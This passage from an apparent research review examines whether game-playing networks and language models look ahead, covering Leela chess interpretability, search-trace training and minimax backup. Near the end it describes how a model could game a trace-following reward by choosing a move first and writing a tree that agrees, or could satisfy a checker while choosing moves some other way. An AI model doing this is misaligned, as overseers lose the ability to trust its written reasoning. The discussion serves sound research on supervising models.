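Look-ahead seems to work in the forgotten puzzles. Patching gives the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. Zeroing the one weight in L12H12 still lowers the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The probe predicts the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network still ranks the right move first just before the last feed-forward step, so the move most often loses first place during that step.

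It is less certain that look-ahead produced the solution each time. Of the solutions, 76.9% are checks and 77.9% are captures, and the earlier layers favour aggressive moves in general, so a layer could rank the right move first just by favouring checks. Sandmann and colleagues removed the L12H12 weight in puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move ranked first one layer before the end. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of them. In the other 70% it stayed first, so either the look-ahead took another route or the solution did not depend on look-ahead.

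To explain this change, Sandmann and colleagues scored each layer's favoured moves using terms from an old version of the Stockfish engine, such as how much a move improves king safety or reduces the opponent's threats. The late layers tend to favour safer moves. The researchers then *steered* the network, adding a fixed direction to its activations to make reducing the opponent's threats count for less. They computed this direction from ordinary positions, not puzzles. Adding it at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

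On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Steering in random directions had a much smaller effect. The steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover solutions the network had already found. It makes the network play more boldly, which helps on puzzles, as Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge. The 71.7% result is good evidence that a preference for safe play keeps the network from outputting many winning moves, but weaker evidence about how the network found those moves.

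When Sandmann and colleagues ran the engine's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so the training objective did not cause the forgetting. Such positions had probably never come up in training, and the network applied to them a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games.

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's own value head also rates the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network plays. So even the myopic rule, with the value head as its heuristic function, would usually have ranked the right move above the one played. Applying that rule takes a separate pass for each candidate move, and the network does not reliably reproduce the result in a single pass.

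### One good line is less than a comparison of replies

Minimax backup requires comparing the opponent's replies as well as following a line and carrying its outcome back. In the small tree, a player who considered only the harmless reply to A would look two plies ahead and still play A.

None of the experiments on Leela tests this comparison directly, because the researchers chose puzzles that leave it out. Jenner and colleagues kept only lines in which the opponent's reply was nearly forced, and Cruz's two-line test was even stricter. When the opponent has only one serious reply to a candidate move, taking the worst reply, averaging the replies and guessing the most natural reply all give nearly the same value. Jenner and colleagues say they studied look-ahead along a single line and did not test whether the network compares lines.

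The evidence on opponents' moves is also limited. Patching the target square of the second ply had little effect of its own, even in puzzles where that square differs from the first ply's. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in their puzzles, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move worse. Cruz's probes predicted the opponent's moves from the activations with high accuracy, but probing alone cannot show that the network uses this information.

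In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how candidate moves compete in a newer Leela network. They broke each layer's computation down into *features*, patterns in the activations that a person can often name, such as "a square the opponent's rook defends". For each position, they found the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's two top moves. On average, the two sets shared 7.05% of their features, and only 1.63% when the network strongly favoured one move. The network therefore seems to score its candidates largely in parallel and compare them only at the end, when it turns scores into probabilities.

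One of Lin and colleagues' case studies shows that an opponent's possible reply can lower a candidate's score. White can give mate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, and Black's rook does not defend that square. When they copied the "rook defends this" feature onto h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. The network is responding to a defended square, however, and a player can learn to count defended squares without comparing replies.

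The same position shows how far the network is from exact search. It gave a pawn capture 35.8% and the immediate mate only 28.8%. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised the mate to 91.7%. The network rarely fails at one ply, solving 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, but its accuracy fell to 89.0% for mate in three and 70.7% for mate in five, which takes nine plies. These figures are high for a single pass, but a complete search would solve every puzzle.

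Cruz's two-line method could be adapted to test for minimax backup by applying to the board the two edits proposed for written traces. Each position would need a candidate move with two plausible replies, one that refutes it and one that loses for the opponent. If the network uses minimax backup, changing the outcome of the losing reply should barely affect the candidate's probability, while making the refutation fail should raise it sharply.

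A large response to the first change would count against minimax backup, but a small one would still be consistent with a network that had learned its search well, because Leela's own search also averages values. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports look-ahead along single lines, and perhaps along two lines at once, but provides little information about choosing between replies.

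### Language models that learn from games

Leela also has an advantage over any language model because it receives the board directly, whereas a language model that learns from written game records first has to work out where the pieces are. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal Othello moves from move sequences, without giving it the rules or a board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes could recover the whole board from its activations. When the researchers edited that internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

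*Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports that similar networks trained on chess records also encode where the pieces are and how strong the players are. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains models to predict the complete state of the game after every move. These experiments cover the current board, not future moves. A language model needs an accurate representation of the board to look ahead, but it could have one and still choose moves by pattern matching. A natural next step would be to run Jenner and colleagues' tests on one of these chess models, with each puzzle written as the moves that led to it.

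The closest thing to such a test on ordinary language models involves tic-tac-toe. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* used reinforcement learning to train models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose good moves. Their play improved a great deal, but probes for strategic facts, such as whether the player has to block, were no more accurate after training than before.

The tic-tac-toe researchers also patched activations between 100 pairs of boards with different best moves. Patching at layer 25 of 28 made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. In Leela, information about a future move has its effect in the middle of the network. The two results are hard to compare because the tic-tac-toe researchers patched only the position where the model gives its answer and did not look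 for future moves elsewhere. They also tested small models on a game that needs little search.

Path-finding puzzles measure more cleanly how many steps a language model can take without writing them down. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used graphs in which several equally long branches leave one starting point. The model sees the list of connections and the end of one branch, and has to name the first step towards it. No local clue helps, so it has to trace the branch through every link. The researchers gave the models no room to write out these steps and, in training, rewarded only the right answer.

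Without writing out the steps, a tiny transformer learned to trace three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with its reasoning switched off and only a few examples. Models trained on five-step problems could handle up to eight steps, although direct training on six, seven or eight failed. When Xu and colleagues let models write out the steps, they solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates. The depths reported without written steps are generous estimates, because the researchers counted a depth as reached if a model did detectably better than guessing.

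Tracing a branch resembles following one line in chess, but it is easier in one respect, because the target end point is already known. A chess player has to find out which end point is good, and an opponent picks every second move. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also found signs of unwritten planning in ordinary prose, where Qwen-3 models represent a word before they reach it, and larger models do so more. In rhyming verse, however, even the large models did not choose the words of a line to lead up to a planned rhyme.

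These results make it plausible that a large language model looks a few plies ahead in four-in-a-row without writing anything. The tournament models wrote such shallow trees that two or three unwritten plies could matter as much as the written ones. The myopic rule might not detect this unwritten lookahead, as the example with candidates D and E showed.

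## Why written lookahead may go unused, and training models to use it

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for why the tournament models might write deeper lines and then ignore them, and more than one may be true. The models' attention may fail to carry values up a tree that stretches over a long text. Training may have taught them to react to visible threats instead of using minimax backup. Or ignoring distant positions may be sensible, because the models track the board less reliably at greater depth. The remedy would be a clearer trace in the first case, a different reward in the second and better board tracking in the third. Studies that train models to search give some evidence about all three explanations.

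### Losing track of the tree

To back up a value for candidate move A, a model has to find the replies to A, which may be thousands of tokens back, separate them from the replies to B, and keep the lowest score. In an ordinary trace, the model may write "let me try something else" without naming the position it is returning to, and it may never state what A is worth after the best reply. If this is the obstacle, a model that ignores its deep lines in a rambling trace should start using them when it receives the same tree in compact form, with every reply listed under its candidate. This would be easy to test on the four-in-a-row traces.

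Related evidence comes from puzzles without an opponent. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026), in *LinTree*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to write out searches for three kinds of puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks, finding a path through a grid with obstacles, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They recorded the same searches in two formats. In one, each step gave an action and the resulting position. In the other, each step also gave the number of the earlier position it started from, which they call a *parent pointer*. They first trained the models to imitate searches by a conventional program, then trained them with reinforcement learning.

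For comparison, the researchers used the same network as the heuristic function of an ordinary search program. The program kept track of the search tree, and the network received only the current position, a possible action and the goal. The table shows the share of puzzles solved, followed by the average number of search steps.

| Puzzle | Trace without pointers | Trace with pointers | Search program |
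|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 97.3% / 8.3 | 100.0% / 7.3 | 99.8% / 8.6 |
| Grid | 94.9% / 14.8 | 100.0% / 14.3 | 100.0% / 17.0 |
| Sokoban | 85.9% / 63.5 | 89.6% / 52.8 | 99.1% / 64.1 |

Without pointers, the model solved fewer puzzles than the search program, even though it could read its whole search history. With pointers, it solved more puzzles in fewer steps and still trailed the program only in Sokoban.

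Some of the failures resemble the one that Chen and colleagues describe. The model's written search reached the goal, but the plan it then gave did not work. In Sokoban, this accounted for 71% of the failures without pointers marking the structure of the search tree and 45% with them, or roughly 10% and 5% of all puzzles.

In *TSLM*, Kim and colleagues also mark the branches of a search, using special tokens, and train a model on complete trees that include the failed attempts. The model solved every test problem in the game of making 24 from four numbers, while a baseline that wrote its attempts one after another solved 17%.

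These results only partly support the attention explanation. To extract a plan from a puzzle search, a model follows the pointers back from the goal and never has to compare an opponent's replies. The puzzle trees are also much larger than the four-in-a-row trees, which hold about six moves, so keeping track of the branches should be less of a problem in four-in-a-row, even in a long text.

### Threats instead of values

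A model that has learned to spot threats would not improve with a tidier trace. It would react to a deep line that ends in a completed four or an unstoppable double threat, but overlook one that ends in a slightly worse position. The compact-tree experiment could help distinguish this explanation from the attention one, provided the tree shows the final boards without scores. With scores, choosing a move would take only arithmetic, and a model might do that correctly even if it never uses minimax backup in a game.

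Training that rewards only right answers gives a model some reason to go no further than spotting threats. Suppose that, in the training positions, the full-tree rule always finds the right move and the myopic rule finds it nine times out of ten. A myopic player then gets 90% of the reward. It can get part of the rest by learning a few more patterns, which may be easier than learning a general procedure for backing up values. Shen and colleagues trained chess models on puzzles, rewarding only the solution, and the models came to write wider trees but hardly deeper ones.

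### When ignoring deep lines is sensible

Chen and colleagues base their third explanation partly on a 2015 paper by Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis, *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. "Model" here means an agent's estimate of how its actions change the world, and the planning horizon is how far ahead it plans. Jiang and colleagues showed that an agent with an inaccurate model can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one used to judge its performance. Planning further ahead accounts for later consequences, but it also leads the agent to choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong. The best horizon gets longer as the model becomes more accurate.

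An invented example shows the trade-off. A player choosing between two moves picks the better one 70% of the time if it judges only by the board immediately after each move. Each further ply of lookahead adds five percentage points, as long as the player still tracks the board correctly. But at every further ply it may lose track of the board, and from then on its choice is no better than a coin flip. The table shows how often the player picks the better move.

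| Chance of keeping the board right, per ply | No further plies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70.0% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 84.0% | 88.4% |
| 85% | 70.0% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 70.9% |
| 75% | 70.0% | 68.8% | 66.9% | 64.8% | 62.7% |

At 99%, the player should look as far ahead as it can. At 85%, it does best by looking two plies further ahead, but gains very little from doing so. At 75%, the myopic choice is best.

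A similar trade-off appears in simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner that tries out short sequences of actions in a learned model of the task. The researchers varied only how many steps it looked ahead, without retraining the network. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, the planner did better than at the standard setting of 6 only on the pole-balancing task. On the other three, its score fell by 8.8% to 85.8%, while planning took more than three times as long.

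Language models also lose track of positions. In Sokoban, Kang and colleagues blocked illegal actions, such as walking into a wall, as the model with parent pointers wrote its search. The share of puzzles solved rose from 89.6% to 98.9%. They suggest that small errors about where the player and boxes were had been compounding over a long search.

In four-in-a-row, errors should compound more slowly because pieces never move, so the position four plies ahead is the current board with four more pieces on it. A model that misreads the board text will misjudge the first ply about as badly as the fourth. Compounding errors therefore seem a weaker explanation for this game than for chess or Sokoban. The model could still have reason to distrust deep lines, because longer lines depend on more guesses about the opponent's replies and are less likely to come true. One could test the explanation by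 inserting a correct diagram of the final position after every line in a trace and checking whether the deeper lines start to affect the move.

A model could learn to rely less on deep lines only from training in which relying on a bad line often led to a wrong answer. It would also have to learn this without learning to stop writing the lines.

### Text that costs the model nothing

Chen and colleagues suggest why models keep writing lines they do not use. Thinking ahead takes a person time and effort, so a beginner who gains little from deep lines has reason not to work them out. A language model usually has no such reason. If its training rewards the answer and ignores the length of the trace, nothing discourages lines that do not affect the decision. This would explain why the model writes the lines, but not why it fails to use them.

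Kang and colleagues did charge for length. A trace earned nothing unless the search was valid and the plan worked. If both conditions held, the reward was

R = 1 − 0.005 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …),

with one term in the brackets for each search step. A correct search of 10 steps earns 0.95, one of 50 steps earns 0.80 and one of 100 steps earns 0.68. The reward for a correct answer never falls below 0.5, so a long correct search always beats a short wrong one. With this reward, the Sokoban model with pointers went from 73 steps to 53 on average, and its success rate rose by four points.

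In four-in-a-row, the same penalty might simply remove the deep lines. The trace would then be a better guide to how the model decides, but the model would play no better. The penalty could also lead the model to do the calculation internally instead of writing it out. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) taught transformers to track a changing state by writing out every step, then gradually removed those steps from the training text. The models learned to give the final state directly, but the more steps the researchers removed, the worse the models did on inputs unlike their training data. Deep search learned this way might fail first in unfamiliar positions, where players need it most.

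### Training on written minimax trees

A more direct approach is to teach the model to do the backup. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did this in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter network with the Gemini architecture from scratch on game data alone, so it cannot hold a conversation. It plays chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting row), Connect Four and Hex.

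The network first learned to list the legal moves in a position with a value for each. For chess, the values came from Stockfish, converted from centipawns into a chance of winning. A one-pawn advantage is about 59% and a three-pawn advantage about 75%. The researchers divided the scale into 64 ranges, each with its own token, so the network writes a value as a single token.

They then fine-tuned the network on search trees written out as text. In their chess example, the search has a breadth of three and a depth of one, which in their terms means one step beyond the first list of values. It goes as follows:

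1. The prompt gives the board and the breadth and depth of the search.
2. The model lists the legal moves with their values. A move to d6 gets the highest.
3. The model takes the three best moves in turn. For each, it writes the board after the move and the values of the moves available there.
4. It passes the results back up to the starting position.
5. It names its move, a capture on g6, which is the only winning one.

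Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first list gives d6 a 72% chance of winning and the capture 65%. The opponent's best reply to d6 cuts the chance to 40%, while the best reply to the capture raises it to 90%. Minimax backup replaces 72% with 40% and 65% with 90%, so it picks the capture. The myopic choice was d6, so this is a diagnostic position. The model's final move is the capture, which agrees with the full-tree rule.

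The training trees came from Stockfish's evaluations and had a breadth of two to five and a depth of one to three. About four million of the ten million fine-tuning examples were search trees, and the rest were ordinary positions. When Schultz and colleagues asked for trees of various sizes, up to a breadth of four and a depth of two, the model's chess rating rose with the number of tokens. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions.

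This is good evidence that a transformer can learn to write out a minimax search and that doing so is associated with better play. It doesn't establish that the written values decide the move, because the main experiments measure playing strength and the shape of the trees, without changing a value to see whether the move changes accordingly. The d6 example suggests that the values matter, but one position isn't enough to tell how often they do.

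The training text may also have left the model a shortcut. Stockfish searches before it scores a move, so its values already take the replies into account. In the training trees, the best move in the first list of values would then usually also be the best after backup, so a model could learn to copy its final choice from the first list. The model did not do so in the example, but training would emphasize the backup more if the first list contained the network's own rough estimates, which the deeper values often overturn.

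This format would make it unusually easy to test whether the model uses its lookahead. Each value is one token, so a researcher could replace the value of a deep reply, delete everything after it and let the model finish the tree, without having to rewrite sentences or remove a verdict. Without editing anything, a program could also read the final tree, compute the minimax choice from the written values and count how often the model plays it. This would require no extraction judge and no guess at the model's heuristic function.

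### Leaving the backup to a program

Schultz and colleagues also had an outside program run the search. The network supplied the values and, in every game except Hex, the boards and legal moves. In Hex, a game engine supplied those because the network had not had enough training in tracking the board. The program searched much as Leela does and played the move it had examined most. The table shows ratings by number of simulations, each of which examines one new position. The chess column gives approximate ratings on an established engine scale, while the other three columns are relative to a simple search program rated 0 in that game.

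| Simulations | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex | Seconds per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | 1278 | 98 | 713 | – |
| 100 | 2988 | 1377 | 342 | 884 | 40 |
| 250 | 3088 | 1432 | 428 | 1002 | 114 |
| 500 | 3131 | 1506 | 445 | 1048 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 1561 | 499 | – | 378 |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 1602 | – | – | 729 |

In chess, 2,000 simulations added 286 rating points, and each doubling from 100 simulations upwards added about 50. The chess ratings are rough, because Schultz and colleagues tied them to ratings from fast games, which a player that takes 12 minutes a move could not play. In Connect Four and Hex, the version without search also used a cruder way of turning the network's predictions into scores. That method lowered the rating by about 50 points in chess, so search probably does not explain the whole gain in those two games.

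Because the program is in charge, deeper values affect the move by construction, so the rise in strength shows that the network's judgements of later positions are good enough to be worth using. In chess, the network's accuracy in writing the position after a move was also 1.000 on the puzzles tested and 0.996 on randomly generated positions. Even at the lower rate, the board would still be right after four plies about 98% of the time. These figures show what training can achieve, but the tournament models may be less accurate because a general-purpose model has had far less practice at any one board game.

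### Search learned from reward alone

Schultz and colleagues trained their network to imitate completed searches. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can also learn to search without examples. In the paper's setting, an agent starts at the root of a hidden tree in which every branching point has k branches. At each step it moves down a branch or back up, and it learns only whether it has reached a branching point, a dead end or the goal. It earns a reward only for reaching the goal. The natural solution is *depth-first search*, in which the agent follows one branch to its end, backs up to the last point with an untried branch, and continues from there.

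The proof concerns a very simple transformer with two attention heads. One head looks up which branches the agent has already tried at its current position and makes them less likely. The other detects a dead end and makes going up more likely. When the agent has tried every branch at a position, the first head has made them all so unlikely that going up becomes the most likely action.

The heads learn this in stages. After training on one-level trees, the agent solves those almost perfectly, but its success rate on a tree with l levels is at most on the order of 1/k^(l−1), where k is the number of branches at each branching point. At this stage it can leave a dead end but has not learned to leave a branching point after all its branches have failed. It learns to do so with further training on two-level trees, and then succeeds on much deeper trees than any it was trained on.

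The result shows that rewarding the final outcome can be enough to teach systematic search, if the training trees include one more level than the simplest case. But in this task, trying the same branch twice ends the attempt with no reward, so an agent that recorded its failures and ignored them would usually fail. A model playing four-in-a-row can write a losing line, ignore it and still win. The hidden tree also has no opponent and no values to pass up from one level to the next, so the proof covers exploration and backtracking but not minimax backup.

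### Rewarding the move or the backup

Chen and colleagues conclude that closing the gap may require training signals that explicitly reward using deep lookahead. The small tree with candidates A, B and C shows how such a signal would differ from a reward for the right move. B is the best move there, but A looks best if the written tree leaves out the reply that scores −3.0.

| What the model writes | Move played | Reward for the right move | Reward for following the written tree |
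|---|---|---|---|
| The whole tree | B | 1 | 1 |
| The whole tree | A | 0 | 0 |
| The tree without the −3.0 reply | B | 1 | 0 |
| The tree without the −3.0 reply | A | 0 | 1 |

If B is the right move, a reward for correct moves reinforces playing B even when the written tree favors A, so it does nothing to make the move depend on the tree. A reward for following the tree reinforces a blunder if the model leaves out whatever would have revealed it. A model could earn this second reward every time by choosing a move first and then writing a tree that agrees.

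Requiring both removes these two cases, and a program could also check the tree itself. Late in a game of four-in-a-row, a solver can give the exact value of every leaf and find any strong reply the model left out. Kang and colleagues' reward does some of this checking, since a correct plan gets no reward if the search that led to it contains an invalid step. However, a model trained to pass such checks may learn to write trees that satisfy the checker while choosing its moves in some other way, which would make the trace less useful for supervising the model.

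Even the first row of the table does not show that the tree led to the move, because a player who always preferred B would get the same reward. Training on paired boards, like those in the chess experiments, would help. The best move differs between the two boards only because of a distant reply, so a player that ignores the reply would be right on only one of them. This training would need carefully chosen positions and a reward for the right move, but no check of the text. The model could still earn the reward by searching inside the network, so researchers would have to edit its traces after training to find out whether it uses what it writes.
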